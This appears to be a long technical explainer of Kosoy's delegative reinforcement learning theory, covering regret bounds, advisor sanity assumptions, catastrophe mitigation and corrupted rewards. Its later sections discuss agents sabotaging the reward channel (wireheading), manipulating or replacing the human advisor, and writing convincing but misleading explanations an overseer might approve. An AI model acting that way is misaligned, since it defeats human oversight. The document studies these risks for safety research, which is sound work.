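The earlier version of the result, in Kosoy's post of October 2017, also applies to worlds that aren't ergodic, like those in the two-world example. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. A commenter, michaelcohen, suspected that the result covered only ergodic worlds and pointed out that removing the unreachable states might leave just one state, but the assumption removes only states that the agent could never enter.

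### Each delegation gives the agent information

The remaining loss of reward happens during the intervals. Part of it comes from delegating, since the advisor may pick a worse action than the agent would have. Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by showing that the agent can expect to learn something from each one and that the total amount to learn is limited.

The proof measures the agent's uncertainty by entropy, which is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses and 0 when the agent is certain. The information the agent gains from an observation is the expected fall in entropy. The agent starts with an entropy of ln N, so its expected gains over the whole run can't add up to more than ln N.

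Suppose the agent delegates because its intended action *a* has failed the check. The hypothesis it drew has a probability of at least η, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes *a* with probability above ε. At least one other surviving hypothesis also has a probability of at least η, and under that one the advisor never takes *a*. Whether the advisor takes *a* is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy proves that the expected gain is at least

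η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε − 1))

For small ε, this is about ηε/2.7. Dividing ln N by this quantity gives an upper bound of order ln N/(ηε) on the expected number of delegations. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had analysed ordinary Thompson sampling in a similar way.

For example, in the three-button machine, once the advisor has idled by pressing *b*, hypotheses 1 and 6 remain, each with probability one half, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. With probability 0.2, the advisor presses the working button, which identifies the true hypothesis and reduces the entropy to zero. Otherwise the advisor idles again and the agent learns nothing. The expected information gain is therefore 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 per delegation, and 0.69/0.14 gives the five delegations the agent needs on average. Kosoy's general inequality guarantees a gain of only about 0.04 here, which would allow up to 18 delegations.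 It is looser because it also has to cover advisors and hypotheses that are much harder to tell apart.

The agent may also delegate when it has discarded its drawn hypothesis partway through an interval and no action passes the check. Every available action then has at least one surviving hypothesis under which the advisor never takes it, so whatever the advisor does, the agent can rule out hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η.

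The number of actions, |A|, appears in the bound because Kosoy's inequality requires ε to be below 1/|A|. An advisor who is ε-sane for one value of ε is also ε-sane for any smaller value, so Kosoy can lower ε where necessary, which changes the factor 1/ε to 1/ε + |A|.

### From delegations to lost reward

One delegation at a bad moment can lose far more than one round's reward, so limiting the number of delegations doesn't by itself limit the lost reward. For example, if a machine gives a reward only after ten presses in a row, an advisor who idles on the tenth round wastes the previous nine as well. Kosoy therefore assumes the worst and counts every interval that contains a delegation as a complete loss.

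She also has to adjust for the agent's random draws. To separate the loss from delegating from the loss from following a wrong hypothesis, she considers an agent that has drawn the true hypothesis for the interval. Her information argument, however, bounds how often the actual agent delegates, and that agent may have drawn any hypothesis. Because the actual agent draws the true one with probability at least η, it delegates at least η times as often as an agent that has drawn the truth. The bound on the second agent's delegations is therefore larger by another factor of 1/η.

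Together, these steps give at most on the order of ln N/(η²ε) lost intervals of T rounds each. Kosoy multiplies by 1−γ to normalise and replaces 1/ε with 1/ε + |A| to get the last term of the theorem.

### The agent also learns from its rewards

The agent can lose reward without delegating if it follows the best policy for a hypothesis that is safe but wrong. For this case, Kosoy uses the fact that the agent draws each hypothesis with the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis.

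Suppose that over the next interval, the agent would average 0.9 per round if it happened to draw the truth, but expects only 0.5 when it allows for drawing something else. The rewards must then depend on which hypothesis is true, so the agent learns something by observing them. Kosoy proves that the information gained in an interval is at least

2η · (reward expected when the draw is right − reward expected overall)²

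In this example the gap is 0.4, so the gain is at least 0.32η. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the agent can go through at most about 7,200 such intervals before the total gain would exceed ln 10. A smaller gap can persist for more intervals, but the loss in each one is smaller. Averaged over all the intervals within the horizon, the loss is at most √((1−γ) · T · ln N / (2η)), which gives the square-root term in the theorem.

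If the rewards carry no information about which hypothesis is true, the gap must be zero, so the agent loses no reward by drawing the wrong one. An agent that uses posterior sampling therefore can't keep losing reward without learning more about which hypothesis is true, whereas the cautious Bayesian agent has no such guarantee.

### Choosing the threshold and the interval

The designer can choose η and T freely. The choice of η trades wrong discards against delegations. With a larger T, fewer intervals end in a poor position, but each wrong draw or badly timed delegation wastes more rounds.

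The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing these losses. Ignoring everything except the horizon, the loss from discarding the truth is η, the loss at the ends of intervals is 1/T, and the loss from delegating is (1−γ)T/η². Setting the first two equal gives η = 1/T, which turns the delegation loss into (1−γ)T³. This equals 1/T when T⁴ = 1/(1−γ). So T should grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4) and η should fall like (1−γ)^(1/4), and every loss is then of order (1−γ)^(1/4), including the one from wrong draws. The full formulas, before rounding T to a whole number, are

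η = ((1−γ) · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄+1))^(1/4) / √N

T = ((t̄+1)³ / ((1−γ) · ln N · (1/ε + |A|)))^(1/4) / √N

To use them, the designer has to know the horizon, a value of ε that holds for the advisor, and the average loss from a recoverable mistake.

### The bound in numbers

With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄+1 = 10, Ξ⁴ is 10⁶ × 2.30 × 15 × 10, or about 3.5 × 10⁸, so Ξ is about 136. Setting the unspecified constant C to 1 for illustration gives the following values.

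| Horizon (rounds) | η | T | Limit on regret | Delegation scale D | D as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 61,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 3.5 × 10¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 610,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 6.1 million | 1 in 5.6 billion |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so with these numbers the bound is uninformative until the horizon passes about 350 million rounds. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 3.5 × 10¹² rounds, or about 110,000 years at one round per second. Because the exponent is 1/4, each further tenfold reduction in the bound requires a horizon 10,000 times longer.

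Delegation, by contrast, becomes rare. At the horizon of 3.5 × 10¹² rounds, the probability that the agent delegates more than 6.1 million times is at most 0.2. Half of this 0.2 comes from the possibility that the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which the theorem sets no limit on how often it delegates. In the imaginary setting, where the agent always keeps the true hypothesis, the information argument gives a smaller figure. With η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, each delegation yields at least 0.000038 units of information, so the expected number of delegations, averaged over the ten hypotheses, is at most about 61,000.

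At a horizon of 3.5 × 10¹² rounds, the regret bound in Theorem 1 includes 0.010 from discarding the truth, 0.009 from the ends of intervals, 0.010 from delegating and 0.0008 from wrong draws. The delegation term is so large because Kosoy counts every interval in which the agent delegates as lost and also divides by η. In this example, that amounts to losing about 35 million intervals of 1,000 rounds.

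The terms add up to about 0.03 on average, or 0.3 for the worst of the ten hypotheses. The table's limit of 0.1 is lower than 0.3 only because C, the constant Kosoy uses in Corollary 1 to absorb the sum of the terms, is set to 1. If C were 3, the horizon needed for a regret of 0.1 would be 81 times longer, because it grows with the fourth power of C.

These figures don't predict how the agent will perform. The three-button machine has N = 6, |A| = 3, ε just below 0.2 and t̄ = 1, which makes Ξ about 34. At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the formula limits the regret to 3.4, although regret can't exceed 1. The agent in the worked example had regret below 0.0022 at that horizon. The bound drops below 1 only after about 1.3 million rounds, long after the agent has stopped asking the human.

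The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every list of six hypotheses with these parameters, including lists whose hypotheses are much harder to tell apart than six wirings of a machine. Kosoy does not prove a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm, or a better analysis of the same one, might give the same guarantee at a much shorter horizon. The theorem does establish that the regret goes to zero and that the agent needs a vanishing share of its rounds to get there, neither of which was obvious for worlds with traps.

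The number of hypotheses, N, has the strongest effect. The horizon needed for a given regret grows like N⁶ ln N, so doubling N from 10 to 20 makes it about 80 times longer. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the world produce about a million hypotheses, for which the bound requires a horizon of about 3 × 10⁴³ rounds to guarantee a regret of 0.1. The information term grows only like ln N, so most of this increase comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis and from the step from the average to the worst case.

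### How the bound became explicit

Kosoy's first theorem about DRL, from October 2017, already had the exponent 1/4. But it described only how the regret shrinks with the horizon for a fixed list of hypotheses, and left everything else in an unspecified factor. It therefore doesn't show how much longer the horizon must be if the list doubles or the advisor becomes less competent.

In 2018, Kosoy tracked these quantities through the same argument and derived the formula for Ξ that appears in the 2019 paper. She left only the constant C unspecified and noted that it could be made explicit too. The 2019 paper states the limit on delegations in the theorem itself, where earlier it had been a step in the proof.

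The 2018 version also relates the cost of a recoverable mistake to the mixing time, which is how long a world takes to settle into its long-run behaviour under the optimal policy. Suppose that after n rounds the probabilities of the states differ from their long-run pattern by at most F · λⁿ, where λ is below 1. The world may also cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm, with a longest period of P rounds. Kosoy proves that

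t ≤ F · (1+λ)/(1−λ) + P

With F = 1 and P = 1, this limits t to 20 when λ is 0.9 and to 200 when λ is 0.99. The horizon needed for a given regret is proportional to t̄+1, so a world that settles ten times more slowly needs a horizon about ten times longer. In learning theory for environments without traps, a closely related quantity called the bias span plays a similar role.

The sharper bound required a slightly stronger assumption about the advisor. In 2017, the advisor only needed some chance of taking an action whose loss of reward vanishes as the horizon grows, but from 2018 on it needs some chance of taking a Blackwell optimal action. Kosoy considered the difference insubstantial and expected that adding a term to the bound would make the weaker condition sufficient again.

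An exponent of 3/4 for the total regret is worse than what is possible in easier settings. *Dimensional Regret Without Resets* cites a bound on normalised regret in deterministic worlds without traps. It falls like (1−γ)^(1/2) with episodes but only like (1−γ)^(1/3) without resets, which correspond to total regret of n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). The bound for delegative inverse reinforcement learning also grows like n^(2/3), but relies on a much stronger assumption about the advisor. All of these are upper bounds, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to traps and how much to the method of proof.

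Kosoy's later work on the bound focused on its dependence on N, the number of hypotheses. She found that other choices of η and T improve this dependence but worsen the dependence on the loss from recoverable mistakes. The algorithm is otherwise the same, so a designer can compute both bounds and use the settings that give the smaller one. *Entropic Regret I Deterministic MDPs* begins a more ambitious attempt to replace the number of hypotheses with the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs and a measure of the hypotheses' complexity. Its first result covers only deterministic worlds without traps.

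## How good must the advisor be, and what must the advisor know?

Kosoy's regret bound assumes an advisor who never enters a trap and who has some chance of taking the best action in every state. Her first version of the theory, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required a much stronger assumption about the advisor. She weakened it in October 2017 and again in November, so the advisor no longer had to be able to prevent every disaster.

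### When only the advisor sees the reward

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the advisor knows how the world works and which outcomes are good, while the agent knows neither. "Inverse" means that the agent infers the goal from someone's behaviour. Kosoy describes DIRL as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards a reward that only the person knows. DIRL also covers environments that aren't MDPs, because what happens next may depend on the entire history.

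An agent that never sees a reward can tell which of two safe actions is better only from the advisor's preference between them. The advisor on the three-button machine idled four times in five, so such an agent would probably conclude that the advisor wants the machine to idle. Kosoy therefore has to assume that the advisor's most frequent action is optimal.

In DIRL, she describes the horizon by a number t and weights a reward n rounds ahead by e^(−n/t), so the agent looks about t rounds ahead. The advisor is a soft maximiser, meaning someone who makes a mistake less often the more it costs. If the loss of an action is the long-run utility it gives up, on the scale from 0 to 1, an advisor with rationality β satisfies

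probability of an action ≤ e^(−β · loss) × probability of the advisor's most likely action

The advisor's most likely action must have zero loss, since a positive loss would require the action's probability to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. A higher β makes high-loss mistakes rarer.

Kosoy proves that the agent's regret goes to zero as t grows if β grows faster than t^(2/3) and the true combination of world and advisor is among the agent's hypotheses. The set of hypotheses may be countably infinite. The result also holds if the agent receives a fixed penalty for each request to the advisor.

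### How a soft maximiser stays out of traps

Tom, a reader, objected in a comment on the post that a soft maximiser takes every action with some positive probability. The advisor will therefore sometimes enter a trap, so an agent that relies on the advisor has a positive probability p of entering one too. Its total loss over t rounds is then at least proportional to pt, which is linear regret.

Kosoy replied that this argument holds for a fixed policy evaluated over longer and longer periods. In her theorem, the advisor's and the agent's policies both depend on t, so the probability of entering a trap is a function p(t) that falls towards zero as the horizon grows, and p(t) · t can grow more slowly than t. Utility in this framework stays between 0 and 1, so no outcome is infinitely bad, and the agent can accept some risk of a trap if that risk vanishes in the limit. This also answers another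 commenter, who suspected that an agent facing an infinitely bad outcome would always prefer to ask.

The three-button machine shows that this advisor avoids some mistakes more carefully than others. Wasting one round on the idle button loses about 1/t of the total utility, while breaking the machine loses nearly all of it. The table gives the highest probabilities that the definition allows, relative to pressing the working button. It uses β = t^(2/3), which is just at the edge of what the theorem requires.

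| Horizon t | β | Idle button | Button that breaks the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.99 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.999 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰ |

As the horizon grows, the advisor becomes almost as likely to idle as to work, but less and less likely to break the machine. Acting alone, it earns only slightly more than half of the available reward.

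Whether a person could meet this condition depends on why they make mistakes. Suppose the reward depends only on the latest action and its result, and the advisor is a soft maximiser of the next reward, with the same strength of preference at every horizon. Kosoy notes that this advisor's β grows in proportion to t, which is more than the theorem requires. But accidental slips of the hand don't become rarer when the agent plans further ahead. With a horizon of a billion rounds, the agent may delegate roughly a million times. An advisor who accidentally presses the fatal button once in a million delegated rounds would then have about a 63 per cent chance of breaking the machine.

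### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The DIRL agent estimates the loss of each action from its current beliefs. It acts if some action has an expected loss below a threshold and delegates otherwise. Kosoy sets the threshold at t^(−1/3)/β. The exponent comes from writing the threshold as t^(−1/x)/β and looking for the best x.

When the agent acts, it loses at most about t^(−1/x)/β per round. Over a horizon of t rounds, this adds up to t^(1−1/x)/β.

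When the agent delegates, it loses on the order of 1/β, because the advisor is a soft maximiser, so the larger a mistake's loss, the less likely the advisor is to make it. An action with loss ℓ adds at most ℓ · e^(−βℓ) to the advisor's expected loss. This bound is largest at ℓ = 1/β, where it equals about 0.37/β. With β = 100, an action that loses 0.01 adds at most 0.0037, while one that loses 0.5 adds less than 10⁻²².

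The number of delegations follows from an information argument like the one for DRL. If every action's expected loss is too high, the best action must differ between the agent's hypotheses, and so must the action the advisor prefers. A loss at the threshold changes the advisor's probabilities by about β times that loss, or t^(−1/x). The information in one observation grows with the square of this change, so the agent gains on the order of t^(−2/x) per delegation. It can therefore delegate on the order of t^(2/x) times before it has learned everything, for a total loss of t^(2/x)/β.

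Raising the threshold increases the losses from acting and reduces the losses from asking. The two are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Each loss is then t^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If β grows in proportion to t, the agent loses a share of about t^(−1/3), the same rate as the n^(2/3) that Kosoy quotes for the total regret of DIRL. This rough estimate leaves out the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis.

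The agent uses most of its delegations to detect the advisor's very slight preference for the working button. At a horizon of a million rounds, the advisor in the table presses that button in 50.25 per cent of delegated rounds and the idle button in nearly all the others. Finding out with 95 per cent confidence which button the advisor presses more often takes about 108,000 observations, or 11 per cent of the horizon. At a billion rounds the preference is ten times weaker, so the agent needs about 100 times as many observations, but these make up only 1 per cent of the horizon.

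### What the agent gains by seeing the reward

In October 2017, Kosoy let the agent see the reward and restricted the worlds to finite MDPs. The advisor no longer has to show the agent which actions are worth taking, so the advisor's most frequent action can be useless, as on the three-button machine.

A merely sane advisor must never enter a trap, whereas a soft maximiser may do so with a tiny probability. This matters even when the advisor isn't acting, because the agent infers that an action is safe if the advisor might take it. Suppose the agent's hypotheses allowed for an advisor who presses the fatal button once in a million rounds. Every button would then have a positive probability under every hypothesis and would pass the safety check, so the agent might break the machine on its first move without asking anyone. To tolerate such slips, the agent would have to leave them out of its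 model of the advisor and account for their risk separately.

The ban on losing long-run value also means that a sane advisor can't delay in dealing with an ongoing danger. Suppose a smouldering fire has a one in a thousand chance of destroying a building on each round until someone puts it out. Every unnecessary round of delay then destroys 0.1 per cent of the building's expected future value, so it is a step into a trap by Kosoy's definition. The advisor would have to put out the fire by the fastest route, and somebody who can do that has little need of the agent. Kosoy considered this a serious defect, because she ultimately wanted to use such agents to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves.

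### Disasters that the advisor cannot prevent

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) addresses this. Each hypothesis now divides the states of its world into three kinds: dangerous, where a catastrophe may happen; safe, where someone has averted it; and corrupt, where the agent can no longer trust its signals.

The new condition on the advisor compares the real situation with an imaginary one. In the imaginary world, the catastrophe never strikes of its own accord, and the imaginary advisor makes no fatal slips. Reality may differ from this only in dangerous states, and there only with a probability δ per round, though it may then differ in any way at all. Kosoy also fixes a reference policy that is optimal in the real world and always reaches safety in the imaginary one. She calls the advisor locally (ε, δ)-sane if the imaginary advisor

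- never moves from a safe state to a dangerous or corrupt one, or from a dangerous state to a corrupt one;
- never takes an action that lowers the long-run value of the safe situation that the reference policy would eventually reach;
- takes the reference policy's action with a probability above ε in every state that isn't corrupt.

An advisor who wanders around the burning building can meet this condition. In the imaginary world the fire never spreads, so wandering loses nothing in the long run. In safe states, the advisor still has to avoid every trap.

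If τ is the average number of rounds that the reference policy needs to reach safety, Kosoy bounds the regret by something of the order of

max(δ/(1−γ), 1) · (τ(1−γ))^(1/4) + τδ

The hypotheses about the safe states, their number and ε stay fixed here, while the other quantities may vary. The last term is roughly the chance that the catastrophe strikes even an agent that knows exactly what to do. In the cases Kosoy considers most interesting, the catastrophe would typically strike well within the horizon, but averting it takes far less time than the horizon. With n = 1/(1−γ) for the horizon, the bound then simplifies to

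δ · n^(3/4) · τ^(1/4)

Without the factor δ, this expression is roughly the number of rounds that a DRL agent may lose while learning. Kosoy multiplies that number by δ because each lost round may add to the exposure to the catastrophe.

An agent with low regret could still take too long to reach safety if the dangerous states gave high rewards. Kosoy's proof prevents this by giving the agent two copies of each hypothesis. In one, every safe state gives the full reward of 1 and every dangerous state gives at most one half, so the agent can only have low regret there if it reaches safety quickly. The other copy halves the ordinary rewards. The agent can't tell the copies apart until it reaches safety, so it has to get there quickly in both.

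The guarantee covers only catastrophes that would take a fairly long time to strike. Suppose a round lasts one second, the horizon is 100 million seconds (about three years), and the best plan takes 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). If we ignore the unknown constant, the bound falls below 1 only if the catastrophe would take at least about four months to strike on average. For a bound of 0.1, it would have to take about three years, as long as the horizon. At a fixed rate of catastrophe, a longer horizon makes the bound worse, so Kosoy has to assume that catastrophes become rarer as the agent plans further ahead.

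### Recognising a solution without being able to find it

In Kosoy's example, an agent can avert a catastrophe that its advisor almost certainly could not. Someone has to enter a secret code of n binary digits. On each round they can type a digit or delete the last one, and the catastrophe strikes with probability δ. Once the code is complete, pressing either digit submits it. The correct code permanently prevents the catastrophe, and any other code causes it.

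The advisor types and deletes digits at random. If a complete code is correct, the advisor submits it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. If the code is wrong, the advisor submits it only with probability δ.

Kosoy sets the horizon at about n⁶ rounds and the average time to a catastrophe at about n⁵. Taken literally, for n = 30 this means a catastrophe happens about once every 24 million rounds. There are over a billion possible codes, so the advisor alone would need on the order of a billion rounds to enter the right one, enough time for dozens of catastrophes. Someone who knew the code could type it in 30 rounds, with about a one in 800,000 chance of a catastrophe in that time.

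Suppose the agent starts with ten candidate codes and ε is 0.1. It can type any code without asking, because the advisor might type any digit. But it must delegate before submitting a code, because submitting it would be fatal if any of the other nine were correct. If the advisor deletes a digit, the agent retypes it and asks again. After 110 refusals the agent can safely drop the code, because an advisor has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing the correct code that many times. Working through the entire list takes fewer than 3,000 rounds, and the total risk of failure is well below one in a thousand.

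This estimate is much better than what the theorem guarantees. For a code of n digits, Kosoy derives a probability of catastrophe of order n^(−1/4) for the agent, while the advisor's approaches 1. If the constant were 1, the agent's probability would be 0.43 for a 30-digit code and would fall to 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

The advisor can't find the correct code but can recognise it, which is all the agent needs. Kosoy compares the example to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposed approval-directed agent, which takes the actions its overseer would approve of. The digits typed so far are like a plan the advisor may or may not approve. In Kosoy's example, though, the agent still chooses its actions for their consequences.

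However, the advisor's judgment has to be extremely reliable. With a 30-digit code, the advisor can approve a wrong one only about once in 24 million requests. People who review complicated plans surely make mistakes more often than that. If the advisor approved one in a thousand wrong codes and the agent happened to try the correct code last, the agent would make 990 requests about wrong codes and probably cause the catastrophe. The theorem can help someone who is bad at finding solutions only if they are very unlikely to approve a bad one.

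Kosoy argues that the remaining requirement, that the advisor be sane in safe states, is reasonably realistic. It requires that the agent can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse, that sacrifices little value, and that leaves no impending catastrophe that only the agent could prevent. For example, the agent might build other systems to maintain safety and then shut itself down. Its actions would then have no effect, so the condition would hold trivially.

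### An advisor who is wrong about the world

All of these theorems in effect assume that the advisor knows the true world, because the agent pairs each possible world with an advisor who behaves sensibly in it. Kosoy admits that this is unrealistic, but the two-world example shows that any such theorem must assume some knowledge of this kind.

Kosoy can still prove a weaker guarantee for an advisor who is uncertain about the world. In the first corollary of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor assigns a probability to each possible world and is a soft maximiser relative to those beliefs. The agent is uncertain about both the world and the advisor's beliefs. It assumes that those beliefs are calibrated, so if it learned that the advisor gives some world a probability of 0.3, it would give that world the same probability. Kosoy proves that the agent's expected utility, calculated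 with the advisor's beliefs, approaches the highest that any policy could achieve by those beliefs.

The proof treats the advisor's uncertainty as part of the world. If the advisor thinks there are two possible worlds, their weighted mixture is itself a possible environment, and the advisor knows that environment exactly. The original theorem then applies to the mixture, because DIRL allows the next observation to depend on the entire history. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the merely sane advisor. The odds of the different worlds change with everything the agent observes, so a mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP with the same states.

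The guarantee is only as good as the advisor's beliefs. Suppose the agent again has to choose between a familiar button that gives a reward of 0.5 per round and a new one that permanently sets the reward to either 1 or 0. If the advisor is 90 per cent sure that the new button is good, the agent learns to press it. If the button turns out to be bad, the agent gets 0 forever, and the corollary still holds. If the advisor is only 30 per cent sure, the agent stays with the familiar button forever. The advisor's beliefs determine the agent's choice here, as the prior does for a Bayesian agent acting alone.

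The agent can do well despite the advisor's ignorance if a single policy could learn to act well in every world the advisor considers possible. The agent's regret then goes to zero in each of those worlds. For example, an advisor who doesn't know which of two slot machines pays more can let the agent find out, because trying both does no lasting harm.

### Actions the advisor does not understand

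A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda asked why anyone should expect to find an advisor who avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes the best one. Whether an action is catastrophic may depend on the agent's plan and its model of the world, so the advisor would have to understand both. The commenter wondered whether Kosoy was assuming highly transparent AI systems, or some process for building up people's ability to oversee them step by step.

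Kosoy recast the objection in terms of hidden thoughts. A person who works alone remembers why they took the last ten steps. If the agent took those steps, the person has to pick up someone else's plan partway through. Even if the agent did what the person would have done, the person can't see the reasoning behind it. So an advisor may be sane when working alone and still make fatal mistakes when taking turns with an agent.

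Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The agent would observe the diary as part of its world, and its hypotheses could include the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects. An agent that plans with the advisor's habits would then keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it before taking over. She hoped for a formal analysis but didn't offer one in the exchange.

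The commenter thought this solved only part of the problem. If the agent is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, there is no reason to expect the advisor to make sane decisions. The agent could explain the plan in the diary first, but that would just amount to transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in not needing a separate technique to add transparency. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without having seen an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either.

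This follows from the safety check if the diary is part of the state. While the diary contains no explanation, the advisor would never start building the reactor, so the agent can't either. The advisor might write an explanation, so the agent may write one. After that, the advisor might approve the reactor.

But the argument also requires the advisor to make sane decisions after reading whatever the agent writes. An agent could write a convincing explanation of a reactor that will explode, using only sentences that the advisor might have written. If the advisor would approve the reactor, the first condition of sanity fails in that state, unless the state counts as corrupt under the theory. With the diary, the advisor no longer has to understand every plan, but must be someone whom no explanation can mislead. That requirement may be easier to meet, but Kosoy's reply gives no reason to think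 that an ordinary person would meet it.

### What the agent has to leave undone

The safety check also limits what the agent can achieve, since every step of its plan must be one that the advisor might take. In theory, the agent loses no reward this way, because there is always some chance that a sane advisor takes the best action. But a real advisor may have blind spots. Suppose the machine had a fourth button that earned 1 per round, while the best of the others earned 0.8, and the advisor had a habit of never pressing the fourth. The agent's hypotheses allow only for sane advisors, so it can't attribute this to habit. As the advisor keeps ignoring the button, the agent grows more confident that it is useless or fatal.

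In the appendix to *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy proves a version of the bound that suits such an advisor better. It compares the agent with an arbitrary reference policy instead of the optimal one. The advisor must take the reference policy's action with probability above ε in every state, and must never take an action that lowers the long-run value of following that policy. The agent then does nearly as well as the reference policy. If the agent's hypotheses describe the advisor in this way, it can reach 0.8 on the four-button machine, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the remaining 0.2.

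An action that the advisor takes extremely rarely, such as a brilliant move, is almost as hard for the agent to use as one they never take, because the agent may have to wait too long for it. With five actions, Kosoy's 2019 bound requires a horizon about 67 million times longer when ε falls from 0.1 to one in a billion.

How much the restriction limits the agent in practice depends on how finely the designer divides up the actions. If each action is a single keystroke, the agent can write a program that no advisor could have written, as long as each character is one the advisor might type at that point. Typing a character is harmless if the agent can delete it. The advisor's judgment matters most at the keystroke that runs the program, which the agent can press only if the advisor might have pressed it too.

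## What if the reward signal, the advisor or the agent's own hypotheses cannot be trusted?

The theorems so far assume that the reward measures what the designer wants and that the advisor stays the same person throughout. An agent may be able to change both through its actions. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways this could happen with a human advisor. The agent could sabotage the channel that carries the advisor's signals ("wireheading"), it could manipulate the advisor, or something else could take the advisor's place. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the agent can no longer rely on the reward or the advisor there.

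Suppose the third button on the three-button machine rewires the reward counter instead of breaking the machine. The working machine earns a real reward of 0.8 per round, and the counter shows 0.8. After the rewiring, the counter shows 1 on every round although the machine does nothing. An agent that relies on the counter will prefer the rewired machine, and it can't discover its mistake from later readings.

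*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies MDPs in which the observed reward can differ from the true one. Traditional learning methods perform poorly in them, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when they try to compensate for the corruption. The paper investigates two remedies. The first is to make the agent's choices partly random so that it optimises less strongly, which limits the damage under some assumptions. The second is to give the agent richer data than the reward alone, which can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensor errors. Delegation is closer to the second, because the agent also observes which actions the advisor takes and avoids.

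### Local sanity

In October 2017, Kosoy extended DRL to corrupt states. Each hypothesis now includes a set U of uncorrupt states, which contains the starting state. The advisor is locally ε-sane if four conditions hold in every state s in U:

1. Every action a with υ(a | s) > 0 leads to a state in U with certainty.
2. Every such action is in A⁰(s), the set of safe actions.
3. υ(a | s) > ε for at least one action a in A¹(s).
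4. T(U | s, a) = 1 for at least one action a in A²(s).

The sets A¹(s) and A²(s) contain nearly optimal actions. Kosoy defines them by writing the value of each action as a series in powers of 1−γ. The safe actions are those with the highest constant term. A¹(s) contains the safe actions with the highest coefficient of 1−γ, and A²(s) contains the actions in A¹(s) with the highest coefficient of (1−γ)². The total reward lost by taking one action from either set approaches zero as the horizon grows.

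The first three conditions require that the advisor never cause corruption, never enter a trap, and sometimes take a nearly optimal action. The fourth requires that in every uncorrupt state, the agent have a nearly optimal action that carries no risk of corruption. In corrupt states, the advisor may do anything.

"Optimal" here refers to the real reward, not the counter. The fourth condition holds on the rewired machine because working earns 0.8, the highest real reward available there. The condition would fail if the best plan by far required surgery on the advisor, because the advisor can't give advice under anaesthetic.

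### Why the regret bound carries over

Kosoy's proof turns the new problem into the old one by replacing all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single dead end that gives a reward of 0 and that no action can leave. An action that led to corruption with probability 0.3 now leads to the dead end with probability 0.3. The agent then runs the usual algorithm on the altered hypotheses.

In the altered world, corruption is an ordinary trap, and the first condition guarantees that the advisor never enters it. The advisor is therefore ε-sane there, and the earlier theorem limits the agent's regret to the order of (1−γ)^(1/4).

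Under the fourth condition, giving up the corrupt states lowers the best attainable utility by at most the order of 1−γ. The agent earns at least as much in the real world as in the altered one, because the two give the same rewards until corruption and no real reward is below 0. So its regret in the real world exceeds the bound for the altered world by at most a term of order 1−γ, which is much smaller than (1−γ)^(1/4) when the horizon is long.

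After this change, the machine with the rewiring button is the same as the original three-button machine, except that the reward is 0.8 instead of 1. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the rewired counter without ever seeing it.

This works only if the agent's hypotheses describe the corruption correctly. They may assign different rewards to a state that one of them treats as corrupt, but they must assign the same reward to any state that they all treat as uncorrupt. If every hypothesis equated the counter's reading with the real reward, rewiring would be the best action under all of them, and a sane advisor would have to do it some of the time. None of the hypotheses would then mark the button as dangerous, and the agent would aim for it.

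### Corruption when only the advisor sees the reward

Kosoy had first treated corruption in DIRL, where the agent sees no reward and also depends on the advisor for its goal. She calls an event avoidable if some policy can avoid it for a long time while keeping most of the value. The advisor may behave arbitrarily after an avoidable event, such as manipulation, but before the event it must act as if the agent would do as badly as possible afterwards.

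She considered this aversion much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may already know the world well enough to notice it and carry on without the advisor. Even an agent with only its initial beliefs would usually do better than the worst possible policy. The definition also treats all corruption alike, however slight.

A commenter on the post objected that the definition of an avoidable event excludes very little when the event does no lasting harm. On the commenter's reading, the policy only has to avoid the event for D(t) rounds, where D(t) grows more slowly than the horizon t and may even stay at 1. If a brick flies at the agent on round 2, a policy that dodges on round 1 and stands still on round 2 is hit every time. But it avoided the brick for one round and lost only a vanishing share of its utility, so "a brick hits the agent before round 3" counts as avoidable.

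I doubt that this reading fits the proof. Kosoy treats all value after the event as lost, and a reward n rounds ahead has weight e^(−n/t). If the policy avoids the event for only one round, nearly all the value would be lost, but after 10t rounds only about 0.005 per cent of the weight is left. The argument therefore works only if D(t) grows faster than the horizon, and a policy that meets this standard must also avoid the event on round 2. A milder version of the objection still holds, because a bound on total utility doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a harm that removes only a vanishing share of that utility.

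### Grading corruption by degree

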